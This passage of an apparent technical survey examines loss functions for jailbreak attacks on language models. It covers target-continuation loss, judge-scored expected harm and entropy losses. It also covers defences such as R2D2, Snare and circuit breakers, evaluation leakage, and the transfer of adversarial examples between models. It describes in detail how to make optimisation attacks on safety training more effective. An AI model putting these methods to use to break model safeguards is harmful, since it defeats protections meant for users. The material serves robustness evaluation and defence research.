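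$$\mathcal{L}(x) = -\log P(C \mid x) - \log P(T \mid C, x)$$

The first part of the loss depends on how often the model complies, and the second on how often a compliant answer starts with the target. On a harmless request that the model always answers, the first part is zero, so the whole loss comes from wording. An evaluator can therefore control for wording by subtracting a harmless-request baseline, which is the loss of the same kind of target on harmless requests, from the loss on harmful ones.

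Here is an invented example with two models, using the total loss over the target:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Loss on harmful requests | 12 | 14 |
| Loss on harmless requests | 2 | 9 |
| Difference | 10 | 5 |
| Implied probability of complying | 0.005% | 0.7% |

Once the baseline is subtracted, model B appears to comply about 150 times as often as model A, even though its higher loss on harmful requests makes it look more robust.

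The baseline alone can't distinguish a habit of wording from training against that wording, since both can raise the loss on harmless requests. For that, the evaluator also needs the version of the model from before the defence training, and a second opening that the model uses naturally. Each explanation predicts a different pattern:

| Explanation of the high loss | Standard opening, harmless requests | The same test before defence training | Attack with a more natural opening |
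|---|---|---|---|
| More reliable refusal | Low loss | Low loss | Still fails |
| Different wording | High loss | High loss | Succeeds more often |
| Training against the wording | Usually high loss | Low loss | Succeeds more often |

These patterns can overlap, because a defence may both make refusals more reliable and discourage a phrase. The last row includes "usually" because training might suppress the opening only after harmful requests. The harmless baseline would then look normal, and only the attack with another opening would reveal the problem. Beyer and colleagues favour the third explanation for the safety-trained models they tested, because the training datasets probably contained openings in the same format.

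### Conditions for a fair baseline

The control works only if the model answers the harmless requests. Xhonneux and colleagues found that R2D2, the earlier defence that trains on GCG attacks, often declined harmless requests phrased in the same grammatical style as the harmful ones. Earlier evaluators had missed this because they used the model's chat template when measuring safety but not when measuring usefulness. If a model refuses the harmless requests too, its baseline includes refusal, and subtracting that baseline would hide the refusal the evaluator wants to measure. Someone therefore has to read the responses. The harmless requests should also match the harmful ones in form and use the same template.

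The subtraction also assumes that the model words its compliant answers the same way for both sets of requests. This is plausible for plain requests, but GCG chooses a suffix to change the wording. If the loss under attack drops below the baseline, the formula gives a probability of compliance above 100%, a clear sign that the suffix is forcing the phrase. The baseline is therefore safest as a check, before the attack starts, of whether a target suits the model. It also relies on the assumption that the target opening always leads to compliance, which is false for many models.

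Researchers sometimes use a relative measure instead of a single loss. *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training* (2024) measures safety as the logarithm of the ratio of a refusal's probability to a compliant response's probability. This accounts for how likely the refusal is, but it still depends on the wording of both responses. If a model becomes 100 times less likely to use the chosen compliant wording but answers just as often with different wording, the measure rises by 4.6 and the model seems safer. A baseline from harmless requests would help here too.

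### R2D2 and leakage from defence training

Beyer and colleagues describe a form of data leakage in which developers train a defence on the same requests and targets that evaluators later use, or very similar ones. The defence then looks more robust than it is. R2D2 is their main example.

*HarmBench* (2024), which introduced both R2D2 and a widely used set of harmful requests, explains how the training works. The researchers kept a pool of 180 prompts, each with its own target. At each step they took a few prompts from the pool, improved them with GCG against the current version of the model, and then updated the model to resist them. One part of the training loss rewards a fixed refusal. Another is

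$$-\log\left(1 - p(T \mid x)\right)$$

which falls as the target becomes less likely, so it directly opposes the loss that GCG minimises. A third part trains the model on ordinary conversations to keep it useful. GCG could no longer reach a low loss on the finished model, and its success rate collapsed.

R2D2 started from the base version of Mistral 7B. Zephyr 7B is the natural comparison because it is a chat model built from the same base, and its developers did not train it to avoid harmful output. The table gives attack success rates from *HarmBench* for these two models and Llama 2 7B, all from 2023 or early 2024. AutoDAN evolves prompts that people wrote, and stochastic few-shot has a language model write new prompts based on earlier ones.

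| Attack | Use of the target | Zephyr | R2D2 | Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | Minimises its loss | 69.5% | 5.5% | 32.5% |
| AutoPrompt | Minimises its loss | 60.5% | 5.5% | 15.3% |
| AutoDAN | Optimises towards it | 75.0% | 17.0% | 0.5% |
| Stochastic few-shot | Selects examples by its probability | 62.0% | 43.5% | 4.3% |
| PAIR | Relies on it little | 58.8% | 48.0% | 9.3% |
| TAP | Relies on it little | 66.5% | 60.8% | 9.3% |
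| Human-written templates | None | 66.0% | 13.6% | 0.8% |

An evaluator who used only GCG would conclude that R2D2 refuses far more reliably than Llama 2. But under PAIR, R2D2 fails about five times as often as Llama 2, and under TAP it is hardly better than Zephyr.

Beyer and colleagues attribute this pattern to the shared targets, since R2D2 resists AutoDAN fairly well but fails against PAIR. Shared targets can't be the whole explanation, because stochastic few-shot also uses the target's probability and succeeded on 43.5% of requests, while human-written templates use no target and did poorly. The structure of the prompt probably matters too, since every attack in R2D2's training consisted of a request followed by a suffix. *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks* (2024) reports a 90% success rate on R2D2 with a differently structured prompt, before any optimisation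 towards a target. The safest reading is that R2D2 learned to resist attacks that resemble GCG, and that the shared target is one part of the resemblance.

The usual precaution against leakage is to train and test on different requests. *HarmBench* forbids developers to tune attacks or defences on its 410 test requests or on close equivalents. Xhonneux and colleagues trained CAT on one set of HarmBench requests and tested it on another. But separating the requests does not prevent leakage if the targets in both sets follow the same pattern, because a model can learn to avoid "Sure, here is" from the training requests and then avoid it on every test request too.

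Beyer and colleagues recommend fixed splits and regular releases of new test sets, perhaps every quarter. Such releases would help more if they also varied the targets. The problem still matters because developers are still extending CAT. For example, *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026) gives more training weight to the adversarial examples with the highest loss.

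### A defence that shapes the loss

R2D2 makes the target harder to reach. Du, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Snare*, went further and trained models to mislead the search. They picked tokens that are rare in ordinary text, which they call traps, and fine-tuned the model so that the gradient favours them. This draws an attack like GCG towards the traps. The fine-tuning also teaches the model to respond to a prompt containing a trap with something harmless that doesn't look like a refusal. An attack then either ends with a useless suffix or finds a working one that contains a trap, which the developer can detect.

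Non-refusals can also mislead evaluators. AutoDAN stops and counts an attack as successful once a response contains no refusal phrase. Du and colleagues tested it on three models. On two of them, every response counted as a success was harmless, and on the third 96% were.

With the defence, the average attack success rate reportedly fell from 53% to 1% over five attacks and three models, but this counts an attack as successful only if its suffix is not traceable. The paper's other figures list 124 harmful responses, of which 109 were traceable. With 100 requests for each combination of attack and model, the success rate is about 8% by the usual definition. The defence still had a large effect, but part of the reported drop comes from detection, which a developer gets only by checking prompts for traps. The training and test requests also both come from the 100 in JailbreakBench, so leakage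 may have improved the results.

One of their experiments bears directly on what a falling loss means. They gave GCG full knowledge of the traps and ran it for longer and longer on a defended version of Qwen-2.5-7B, an open model from 2024:

| Optimisation steps | Average loss | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.190 | 0% |
| 2,000 | 1.070 | 0% |
| 4,000 | 0.952 | 0% |

The attack steadily reduced its loss but made no progress on the evaluator's measure. This is only one attack on one model, and GCG succeeded on just 28% of requests even without the defence. The losses were also still high. If they are averages per token, as is usual, a loss of 0.952 on a target of 20 tokens corresponds to a probability of about five in a billion. The model may never have produced the target, so the result doesn't show that it recovered after doing so.

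Du and colleagues describe the loss on defended models as lower than on undefended ones in one place and higher in another. The first comparison divides each loss by its starting value, so the two descriptions could both be true if the loss on a defended model starts higher and falls by a larger proportion but stays above the loss on an undefended model.

Snare resembles gradient masking in that an attack may fail because its search was misled. But when an image classifier's gradients vanish, the loss stops improving, which an evaluator can notice, whereas under Snare the loss keeps improving. A better search on the same loss, such as one that uses no gradients, often defeats a masked classifier. Snare's training, however, also changes which inputs have a low loss, so even a perfect search could end at a harmless input.

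The other attacks on Snare confirm that zero success under one loss doesn't establish robustness under another. If traceable successes are counted, GCG obtained 9 harmful responses in 300 attempts on the three defended models. Another attack, which drops some of the usual search constraints so that its suffixes work on more models, obtained 91. The prompts that produced these 91 responses all contained traps, so a developer who screened for traps could have blocked them, but the models did not refuse. Du and colleagues say that attacks which rephrase a request without searching for a suffix are outside the scope of their defence.

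### Targets chosen for each model

Since models word their answers differently, evaluators can give each model its own target. Zhu and colleagues select targets for each model and request by two criteria. A good target should already be fairly likely before the attack, and the model should usually go on to give a full harmful answer when it starts with that target. The first criterion makes the target easier to reach, and the second makes reaching it more meaningful. They also tried several targets $y^{(1)}, \dots, y^{(k)}$ at once, with the loss

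$$-\log \sum_{j=1}^{k} p(y^{(j)} \mid x)$$

This loss is low when any of the openings is likely, which better reflects the many ways a compliant answer can begin.

GCG was run four times on each of 50 harmful requests, and only complete, realistic answers counted as successes. The models date from 2023 and 2024.

| Model | Standard target | One chosen target | Four chosen targets |
|---|---|---|---|
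| Llama 2 7B | 13.0% | 24.0% | 26.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 12.8% | 54.6% | 54.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16.8% | 45.0% | 60.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 11.2% | 42.0% | 40.0% |

All four models look about equally robust with the standard target, but Llama 3 fails more than twice as often as Llama 2 with targets chosen for each model. The search algorithm and the requests were the same, so the standard target had hidden a large difference between models.

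The standard target had also obscured why attacks failed. With it, Llama 2 refused outright 72% of the time and Gemma 2 only 4%. Gemma 2 usually gave an answer that was off-topic, unrealistic or sarcastic. Across all four models, attacks that reached a lower loss met fewer refusals but more of these evasive or incomplete answers, so the failure rate stayed above 80%. Prefilling the standard opening, which amounts to a loss of zero, also helped little. With a single chosen target, Llama 3's refusals fell from 46% to 24%, and its incomplete, unrealistic or off-topic answers from 42% to 22%. On Llama 3.1, refusals fell from 48% to 18%, but unrealistic or off-topic answers rose from 18% to 33%. On Gemma 2, such answers fell from 68% to 35%, but refusals rose from 4% to 17%.

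Even with a model-specific target, the attack controls only the opening, so a model can begin with the target and then give a useless answer. Choosing the targets also takes a lot of computation, because the evaluator has to sample and judge many responses. Zhu and colleagues used the same judge to select targets and to score the attacks, which could favour openings that fool that judge. They found similar relative improvements with three other judges, so this bias is unlikely to explain the gains.

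The targets also differ in length and in how likely they are before the attack begins, so their losses can't be compared between models. Evaluators can compare success rates instead, provided they put the same effort into choosing targets for every model. A weaker target would make a model look more robust than it is, as the standard target did for Llama 3.

It is unclear how often evaluators need to choose a new target. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) trained 150 models, some of which differed only in the random seed, and compared 91 ready-made attack templates on each. When two models had the same data and safety training but different pretraining seeds, the same template was best for both in only 27% of pairs. The figure was 67% when the models shared a pretraining run and differed only in the seed of the safety training.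 The study tested prompt templates on models with only a billion parameters, so the result may not apply to targets. Still, it suggests that a probe chosen on one model can be a poor choice for a near copy.

Developers can also use the new target openings in safety training, which Zhu and colleagues recommend because the defences in use at the time did not generalise to them. Evaluators then need different openings to test the resulting model, or the leakage seen with R2D2 will recur.

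## Losses that score the whole response

Even a target chosen for each model covers only the opening of the response. A more direct method is to let the model respond, have a judge score the whole response, and search for an input that raises the score. Geisler and colleagues based a loss on this idea in 2025 and tried it with two existing search methods.

### The expected score

Suppose that a judge gives each response $y$ a score $s(y)$, from 0 for harmless to 1 for harmful. The same input can lead to many different responses, and the expected score is the average over all of them, weighted by how likely the model is to give each one:

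$$J(x) = \sum_y p(y \mid x)\, s(y)$$

The attack looks for the input $x$ with the highest expected score.

What this number means depends on the judge. A judge is calibrated if its score for a response equals the probability that the response is harmful, so that 70% of the responses with a score of 0.7 really are harmful. For a calibrated judge,

$$J(x) = \sum_y p(y \mid x)\,P(\text{harmful} \mid x, y) = P(\text{harmful} \mid x)$$

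The expected score is then the probability that the model gives a harmful response to $x$. A higher value always means a stronger attack, so the loss is consistent.

The target-continuation loss is a special case in which the judge gives a score of 1 to responses that begin with the target and 0 to all others. The expected score under this judge is $P(T \mid x) = e^{-\mathcal{L}(x)}$, so lowering the loss is equivalent to raising the expected score. Geisler and colleagues call the usual loss a biased estimate of the expected score. It uses one fixed response, assigns it a score of 1, and leaves out everything else the model might write.

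Here is an invented example with two inputs and four kinds of response:

| Response | Score | Probability with input A | Probability with input B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target opening, then a harmless answer | 0 | 60% | 5% |
| Target opening, then a harmful answer | 1 | 5% | 5% |
| Different opening, harmful answer | 1 | 5% | 50% |
| Refusal | 0 | 30% | 40% |
| **Target-continuation loss** | | 0.43 | 2.30 |
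| **Expected score** | | 0.10 | 0.55 |

An attack on the target-continuation loss would keep input A, although input B produces harmful answers more than five times as often.

### Estimating the gradient from samples

The sum in the expected score has far too many terms to compute. The judge's score for a sampled response also has no gradient with respect to the input, because sampling picks whole tokens. Policy-gradient methods, which come from reinforcement learning, get around both problems. The oldest of them, REINFORCE (1992), relies on the identity

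$$\nabla_x J(x) = \sum_y p(y \mid x)\, s(y)\, \nabla_x \log p(y \mid x)$$

The right-hand side is an average over the model's own responses, so an attacker can estimate it from a few samples. Each term is the gradient of one response's log-probability, multiplied by that response's score. To reduce noise, the attacker first subtracts from each score the average score of the other samples. If three responses score 0.9, 0.2 and 0.1, their weights become 0.75, −0.30 and −0.45, and the attacker tries to make the first response more likely and the other two less likely. The attack therefore has several targets to approach or avoid, and they change as the model's responses change.

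Developers normally use REINFORCE to train a model, changing its parameters rather than the prompt. *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (2025) shows that, with yes-or-no rewards, REINFORCE maximises the probability of a rewarded answer, while the popular variant GRPO approximately maximises the arcsine of that probability's square root. In an attack on a single request, the same input would maximise both quantities, because both rise with the probability of success.

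### The same search with a different loss

Geisler and colleagues tested the new loss on 200 HarmBench requests and five open models from 2023 and 2024. They ran both GCG and the 2024 version of projected gradient descent for text once with each loss. They kept each search's settings except for a few changes to how the attack accepts candidates and picks its final input. A judge scored one greedy response per request.

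| Model | GCG: target loss | GCG: expected score | Projected gradient descent: target loss | Projected gradient descent: expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1.1 2B | 57% | 88% | 56% | 82% |
| Gemma 1.1 7B | 63% | 87% | 54% | 84% |
| Llama 2 7B | 32% | 56% | 17% | 22% |
| Llama 3 8B | 35% | 73% | 57% | 69% |
| Vicuna 1.5 7B | 86% | 95% | 87% | 94% |

The five-point gain on Llama 2 under projected gradient descent could be chance, but the other gains are too large for that. On Llama 3, GCG's success rate rose from 35% with the old loss to 73% with the new one, which lowers the upper bound on the model's refusal robustness on these requests from 65% to 27%. Llama 2 and Llama 3 had looked alike under GCG with the old loss, but Llama 3 fails clearly more often with the new one. Zhu and colleagues also found that Llama 3 failed more often than Llama 2 when they chose targets for each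 model.

The search method still affects the attack's success rate. With the old loss, switching from GCG to projected gradient descent raised the rate on Llama 3 by 22 points.

Wu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ECHO*, made a similar comparison with a search that edits whole words and needs no gradients. On 100 requests to Llama 2 7B, the search succeeded 8% of the time when it ranked candidates by the likelihood of a compliant opening, 59% when it ranked them by a harmfulness score for the full response, and 1% when it ranked them at random. The comparison probably favors the harmfulness score, because the researchers had tuned their mix of edits to raise that score. Their compliant opening was also just "Sure, here is", without the restatement of the request that Zou and colleagues included to keep the model on topic.

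Beyer, Scholten and colleagues (2025) found much smaller gains from Geisler and colleagues' loss in *Sampling-Aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models*. They ran GCG with both losses on 100 HarmBench requests, using half as many steps as Geisler and colleagues and a different judge for the final scores. With one response per request, attacks on Llama 3.1 8B succeeded on 37% of requests with the new loss and 32% with the old one. The old loss also reached 37% on this model in another of the paper's comparisons, so the difference may be noise. The largest gain was on Gemma 3 1B, from 25% to 37%.

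Both losses mainly made refusals less common. On most models, the share of non-refusals that were harmful hardly changed, although Beyer and colleagues had expected the new loss to make compliant answers more harmful. They could not explain this, and using their final judge inside the search gave similar results. The new loss may therefore have an advantage more because it accepts any opening that leads away from a refusal than because it distinguishes useful answers from useless ones.

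### The result on circuit breakers

Circuit breakers are a defence that disrupts a model's internal state when it begins to produce harmful text. Geisler and colleagues report in their abstract that the new loss raised GCG's success rate against Llama 3 8B with this defence from 2% to 50%, but the two figures come from different sets of requests.

The attack needs a compliant starting response, which is normally the standard target. The table shows the results of changing the loss, the starting response or both. Model-specific targets are chosen by the method of Zhu and colleagues, here for the undefended Llama 3.

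| Loss | Target or starting response | Llama 3 8B | With circuit breakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target loss | Standard | 35% | 2% |
| Target loss | Model-specific | 70% | 14% |
| Expected score | Standard | 73% | 23% |
| Expected score | Model-specific | 81% | 48% |
| Expected score | Harmful response from an earlier attack | Not tested | 50%, on a subset of requests |

The 50% success rate covers only requests for which an earlier attack on the undefended Llama 3 had succeeded, and the search started from the harmful responses to that attack. If these requests are the 73% for which the new loss worked on the undefended model, and the later attack would have failed on all the others, the success rate over all 200 requests would be about 37%.

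Changing only the loss raised success from 2% to 23%. Geisler and colleagues also compare their 50% with the 14% for the old loss with model-specific targets, but 48% is the fairer figure because both attacks then use the same targets. The loss makes a large difference in either comparison. Changing the starting response also makes a large difference, raising success with the new loss from 23% to 48%. On the undefended model, either change alone achieves most of the gain, so an evaluator who wants to avoid scoring whole responses could get nearly the same result by choosing better targets.

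Results from other tests of this defended model vary widely. Sabbaghi and colleagues reached 44% with fluent prompts and the old loss, so an attack can be stronger without a new loss. Beyer and colleagues measured 4% with the new loss and 3% with the old one. Their shorter search may partly explain these results. Geisler and colleagues observed that the defended model often starts to stutter late in its responses, and a stricter judge may not count such text as harmful.

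### Proposing changes and choosing among them

GCG uses the loss both to propose substitutions and to choose among them. Geisler and colleagues separated these two uses on Llama 3 8B by combining three sources of proposals (random, the old loss and the new loss) with two ways of choosing (the old loss and the new loss).

The old loss was good enough for proposing candidates but not for choosing among them. Even with randomly proposed candidates, the attack beat ordinary GCG by a wide margin when it used the new loss to choose. The ablations used only 50 requests, so smaller differences between the variants are uncertain.

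Errors in choosing an input probably do more harm than errors in proposing one, which waste only a single test each. When the attack chooses badly, it discards a better input and starts every later step from the worse one.

Choosing among candidates also takes the most time. In a test on Llama 3, it took 1.2 of the 1.3 seconds in a step of ordinary GCG. A step with the new loss took 2.6 seconds when the responses were short and harmless, and 13.2 seconds when they were long and harmful. Choosing took 8.9 of those 13.2 seconds, and the judge only 0.6. The attack saves time by generating and scoring a few responses once per step instead of generating new ones for every candidate. It then calculates how likely each candidate makes those responses, which takes longer for a long response than for a short target. Despite the slower steps, the new loss achieved a higher success rate on Llama 3 for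 most amounts of computing time.

### Dependence on the judge

A search can raise a judge's score by making the responses more harmful, or by finding responses that the judge overrates. A judge calibrated on ordinary responses can still overrate the unusual ones that the search looks for.

The experiments with projected gradient descent give some idea of the size of this effect, because Geisler and colleagues used a smaller judge during the search than for the final scores. When both judges scored responses of the same length, the search judge counted more successes than the final judge. Across the five models, the gap averaged 13 points with the new loss and only 3 with the old one, so part of the apparent improvement was specific to the search judge. The new loss still scored higher with the final judge on four of the five models at that length, and on all five when the responses could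 be longer. The GCG experiments used one judge for both purposes, so they can't show such a gap. The researchers printed a random selection of successful responses and saw no systematic problem in them.

Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *NonTextual Target Attack*, also replaced the fixed target, with the probability of "unsafe" according to a safety classifier. It made little difference which of four classifiers guided the search. On Llama 3, the success rate was between 95% and 97% each time, as measured by one of the four. Three general-purpose models from other developers gave lower figures for the default version:

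| Judge | New attack | GCG |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier used in the search | 95% | 39% |
| GPT-4o | 82% | 43% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 56% | 44% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 64% | 27% |

The new attack wins under every judge, but its lead ranges from 12 to 56 points. Huang and colleagues also changed the search and stopped every attack after 100 steps, so the lead doesn't come from the loss alone.

A developer can also design a defence to mislead the judge. *Proactive defense against LLM Jailbreak* (2025) proposes that a chatbot give spurious responses that contain nothing harmful but that an attacker's judge scores as harmful. An attack that maximises the judge's score would stop at such a response and count it as a success. Like training a model to avoid "Sure, here is", this defence distorts the evaluator's measurement, but it makes the model look less robust instead of more.

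One safeguard is to score the final results with a judge not used in the search. *Steerable by Design* (2026) does this in attacks on a different kind of training, which steers the concepts a model expresses. Its preferred judge needed too much compute to run inside the search, so a small model trained to imitate that judge guided the attack, and the preferred judge scored every reported result. Wu and colleagues likewise used a small judge for the search and others for the results. They also asked two people to read 200 responses without seeing the scores, and each agreed with the final yes-or-no judge on more than 90% of them.

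### Noise and the limits of consistency

The expected score is hard to estimate from a few samples when the judge nearly always gives scores close to 0 or 1. If 10% of a model's responses to some input are harmful, four random responses will all be harmless 66% of the time, and the input will look no better than one the model always refuses. More samples would help, but each one takes more compute.

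Geisler and colleagues found that adding a single random response to the fixed target left the attack's success rate on Llama 3 at about 35%. The rate rose when they selected responses that gave the search more to learn from, including harmful ones that had already appeared. This selection biases the estimate because it no longer reflects how often the model gives each response.

They therefore describe the loss as only asymptotically consistent. The guarantee applies to the expected score, which an estimate approaches as the number of unbiased samples grows, and doesn't cover a version that uses a handful of selected responses. Subtracting the average of the other scores also means that losses from different steps aren't strictly comparable, because the average changes with the responses. The researchers found that the loss still tracked the attack's progress well, but they used a modified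 version to pick the final input. An evaluator can't use the final value of this loss to compare models and has to count harmful responses instead.

### A loss without a target or a judge

Beyer and colleagues proposed a loss that avoids dependence on either a target or a judge during the search. It looks only at the first token of the response and favours inputs that make this token hard to predict. The measure of unpredictability is the entropy,

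$$H(x) = -\sum_v p(v \mid x) \log p(v \mid x)$$

where the sum covers the tokens that may sensibly start a response. If a model gives one token a probability of 97% and three others 1% each, the entropy is 0.17. If all four are equally likely, it is 1.39.

A model trained to refuse puts most of its probability on a few refusal openings. Raising the entropy spreads that probability over other openings, some of which lead to compliance. The loss does not specifically target harmful openings, so it is useful mainly to an attacker who samples many responses and needs only one to be harmful. The table compares it with the target-continuation loss after a full GCG run on 100 requests. When 50 responses are sampled per request, a request counts as broken if the judge rates any of them harmful.

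| Model | One response: target loss | One response: entropy | 50 responses: target loss | 50 responses: entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 20% | 6% | 87% | 79% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 37% | 29% | 79% | 84% |
| Llama 3 8B with circuit breakers | 2% | 1% | 11% | 7% |
| Llama 2 7B with deeper alignment | 4% | 1% | 52% | 55% |

The entropy loss does worse when the attacker samples one response. With 50 responses, the differences are small enough to be chance. Surprisingly, a loss with no information about harm then does as well as one that targets a compliant answer. This suggests that much of GCG's success with repeated sampling comes from moving the model away from its usual refusal.

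The entropy loss also works faster. After five steps on Llama 3.1, the attack had succeeded on 64% of requests with the entropy loss and 46% with the target loss. Sampling 50 responses to each request without any attack also gave 46%, so five steps with the target loss had apparently achieved nothing. Sampling 1,000 responses raised the no-attack figure to 65%.

Qi and colleagues trained the last model in the table to return to a refusal after a harmful opening. Beyer and colleagues suggest that the entropy loss breaks this model by finding openings that the training did not cover. But the ordinary target loss did about as well, so the result is weak evidence for this explanation.

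Responses obtained with the entropy loss begin more like the model's answers to harmless requests. They also can't contain mistakes carried over from a target. In one HarmBench item, the request and the target name different kinds of scam, and the attack with the target loss produced a script for the one in the target.

### Newer models and current evaluations

Evaluators have been slow to adopt these losses. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) includes PEZ among its robustness tests, with an affirmative answer as the target. PEZ was already a weak attack in 2023, so its low success rate against a model is weak evidence that the model is robust. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) uses an affirmative target in two gradient-free searches. Both papers also use PAIR, which depends much less on the opening of the response.

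The expected score should work well for models that reason before answering, because a judge can score the final answer regardless of the reasoning before it, and the attacker no longer has to decide where to put the target. But each sample must include the whole chain of thought, which makes the attack even slower. Huang and colleagues report a 99% success rate on a 7B model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, as measured by the two classifiers they used for their main results.

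Most of the models in these experiments date from 2023 to 2025. Wu and colleagues also tried their method on GPT-5.4, a commercial model from 2026, and succeeded on 10% of requests, trying up to 25 inputs for each. They had optimised those inputs on other models rather than on GPT-5.4 itself, so the figure doesn't show how much a better loss would reveal about its robustness.

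## Whether attacks transfer between models

A loss-based attack needs at least a model's token probabilities, and many attacks also need its gradients. Companies that sell access to a chatbot usually withhold most of this information. An evaluator can instead optimise an input on an open model and try it on the closed one, as Wu and colleagues did with GPT-5.4. If the input also works on the closed model, it has transferred from the source model to the receiving model.

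Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, distinguish two kinds of transfer. A suffix optimised for one request transfers between requests if it also works on another request to the same model. It transfers between models if it works on a model other than the one it was optimised on, with the same request or a new one.

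Evaluators report the transfer rate as a share of either all requests or only the inputs that worked on the source model. If an attack breaks the source model on 40 of 100 requests, and 10 of those 40 inputs also work on the receiving model, the rate is 10% by the first method and 25% by the second. The first rate depends on the attack's strength against the source model as well as its ability to transfer. *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues, 2017) used the second method for image classifiers and also excluded images that the receiving classifier got wrong without the attack.

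### Why one altered image fools several classifiers

An image altered to fool one classifier often fools another, even if the two have different architectures and different training data. Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, derived a formula for small changes. Let $g_s$ be the gradient of the source model's loss with respect to the image, and $g_r$ the gradient for the receiving model. If the budget limits the length of the change to $\epsilon$, the best change for the source is a step of that length along $g_s$. It raises the receiving model's loss by about

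$$\Delta L_r \approx \epsilon \, \frac{g_s \cdot g_r}{\|g_s\|} = \epsilon \, \|g_r\| \cos\theta$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the two gradients. An attack computed directly on the receiving model would raise the loss by $\epsilon \|g_r\|$. If the cosine is 0.4, the transferred attack therefore achieves 40% of that. The length $\|g_r\|$ depends only on the receiving model and reflects how vulnerable it is to any attack. The cosine depends on both models.

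Demontis and colleagues add a third factor, how much the source model's loss would change after retraining on different examples of the same kind. If it would change a lot, the attack has probably exploited a quirk of that model. They tested this on classifiers that tell handwritten 8s from 9s. They built a simple and a complex version of each type of classifier, and trained the source and receiving models on separate images. Attacks on the simpler sources transferred better on average, even when those sources had a fifth of the training data. Transferred attacks also tended to come closer to the strength of direct ones when the two models' gradients were better aligned.

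Under the formula, a transferred attack can never do more damage than a direct one, but the formula relies on a linear approximation of the loss. In experiments on a different threat, in which the attacker corrupts the training data, Demontis and colleagues found that transferred attacks sometimes did more damage than direct ones. They suggest that a smoother source model can help the search find a better solution. Others had already seen transferred attacks outperform direct ones with altered images, where this can be a sign of gradient masking.

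Tramèr and colleagues looked at distances between decision boundaries, the borders where a classifier's label changes, instead of gradients. For one network trained on handwritten digits, an image had to move 1.64 units on average in the direction of the attack to cross the boundary. A second network's boundary lay only 0.32 units from the first in that direction, or 0.63 units if the second network had been trained on adversarial examples. The attack moved each image by 5 units, which was usually enough to cross both boundaries. *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (2016) also reports well-aligned boundaries in classifiers of photographs, and gives this as a partial explanation of transfer.

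Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) offer one explanation for why separately trained classifiers draw similar boundaries. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, they argue that image collections contain patterns that predict the label well but can be reversed by a tiny change to the image. They call these patterns non-robust features. People don't notice them, but a classifier trained only for accuracy uses whatever predicts the label, so two classifiers are likely to learn many of the same ones.

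In their main experiment, Ilyas and colleagues tested this by altering each training image slightly so that an ordinary classifier would assign it a chosen wrong class, then changing its label to that class. To a person, the new training set looks mislabelled, but a new classifier trained on it reached good accuracy on ordinary, correctly labelled test images. It could only have learned this from the alterations, so they must carry information that is useful on real images. Ilyas and colleagues don't claim that every adversarial example works this way, and they cite constructed ones that don't.

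Transfer can also fail between two vulnerable classifiers. In the 2017 paper by Tramèr and colleagues, a linear and a quadratic classifier told 3s from 7s with more than 98% accuracy, and attacks transferred between them more than 60% of the time. The researchers then gave two central pixels opposite signs in every 3 and equal signs in every 7, a cue that only the quadratic classifier can use. Small changes still fooled each classifier, but the change that fooled one did not fool the other. A classifier can therefore resist every attack transferred from a particular source and still be easy to fool directly.

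### Making a classifier choose a particular label

Most of this transfer is untargeted, so any wrong label counts as a success. A targeted attack has to make the receiving classifier choose one particular wrong class. This is harder to transfer because the image must land in the region of that class rather than anywhere outside the correct one. Weng, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Logit Margin Matters*, optimised 100 images on four open classifiers together and sent them to Google's commercial image-recognition service. With the same loss, 51% of the untargeted attacks and 16% of the targeted ones succeeded.

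Part of the difficulty came from how researchers ran the attacks. *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples across Deep Neural Networks* (2023) describes work from 2021 which found that earlier evaluations had stopped after only a few steps. With enough steps, even simple methods transferred well, and a plain logit loss improved the results by a large margin. For a target class $t$, this loss is

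$$L_{\text{logit}} = -z_t$$

The gradient of the cross-entropy loss toward a target class shrinks as the source model assigns that class a higher probability. An attack on the source model itself has succeeded by the time the gradient is small, but an attack meant to transfer has to go further, because the other classifier's decision boundary may lie beyond the source's. The gradient of the logit loss with respect to the target's logit $z_t$ is always −1, as *Improving Transferable Targeted Adversarial Attack via Normalized Logit Calibration* (2024) points out, so the attack keeps raising that logit even when the source already assigns the target a high probability.

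Weng and colleagues compared the two losses on 1,000 photographs. They also tried cross-entropy with every logit divided by 5, which delays the fading of the gradient. With two classes and a gap of 10 between the logits, this division raises the factor that multiplies the gradient from 0.00005 to about 0.024. The table gives the targeted transfer rates after 300 steps.

| Source → receiving classifier | Cross-entropy | Cross-entropy, logits divided by 5 | Logit loss |
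|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 → DenseNet-121 | 42.7% | 77.8% | 71.8% |
| ResNet-50 → VGG-16 | 29.1% | 66.1% | 62.4% |
| DenseNet-121 → ResNet-50 | 18.4% | 47.5% | 43.5% |
| VGG-16 → DenseNet-121 | 0.3% | 7.8% | 13.9% |
| Inception-v3 → DenseNet-121 | 1.9% | 3.3% | 3.0% |

After 20 steps, the transfer rates from ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121 were 27.0% with cross-entropy and 31.4% with the logit loss, so most of the difference between the losses appears later in the run. The source model matters as much as the loss. Hardly any attacks from Inception-v3 transferred with any of the losses.

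Small gradients can't be the whole explanation, because these attacks use only the gradient's sign. Cross-entropy also weights each rival class by its probability, so late in a run almost all the weight may fall on one or two close rivals. Dividing the logits spreads the weight over more classes, which probably gives a direction that works better against other classifiers.

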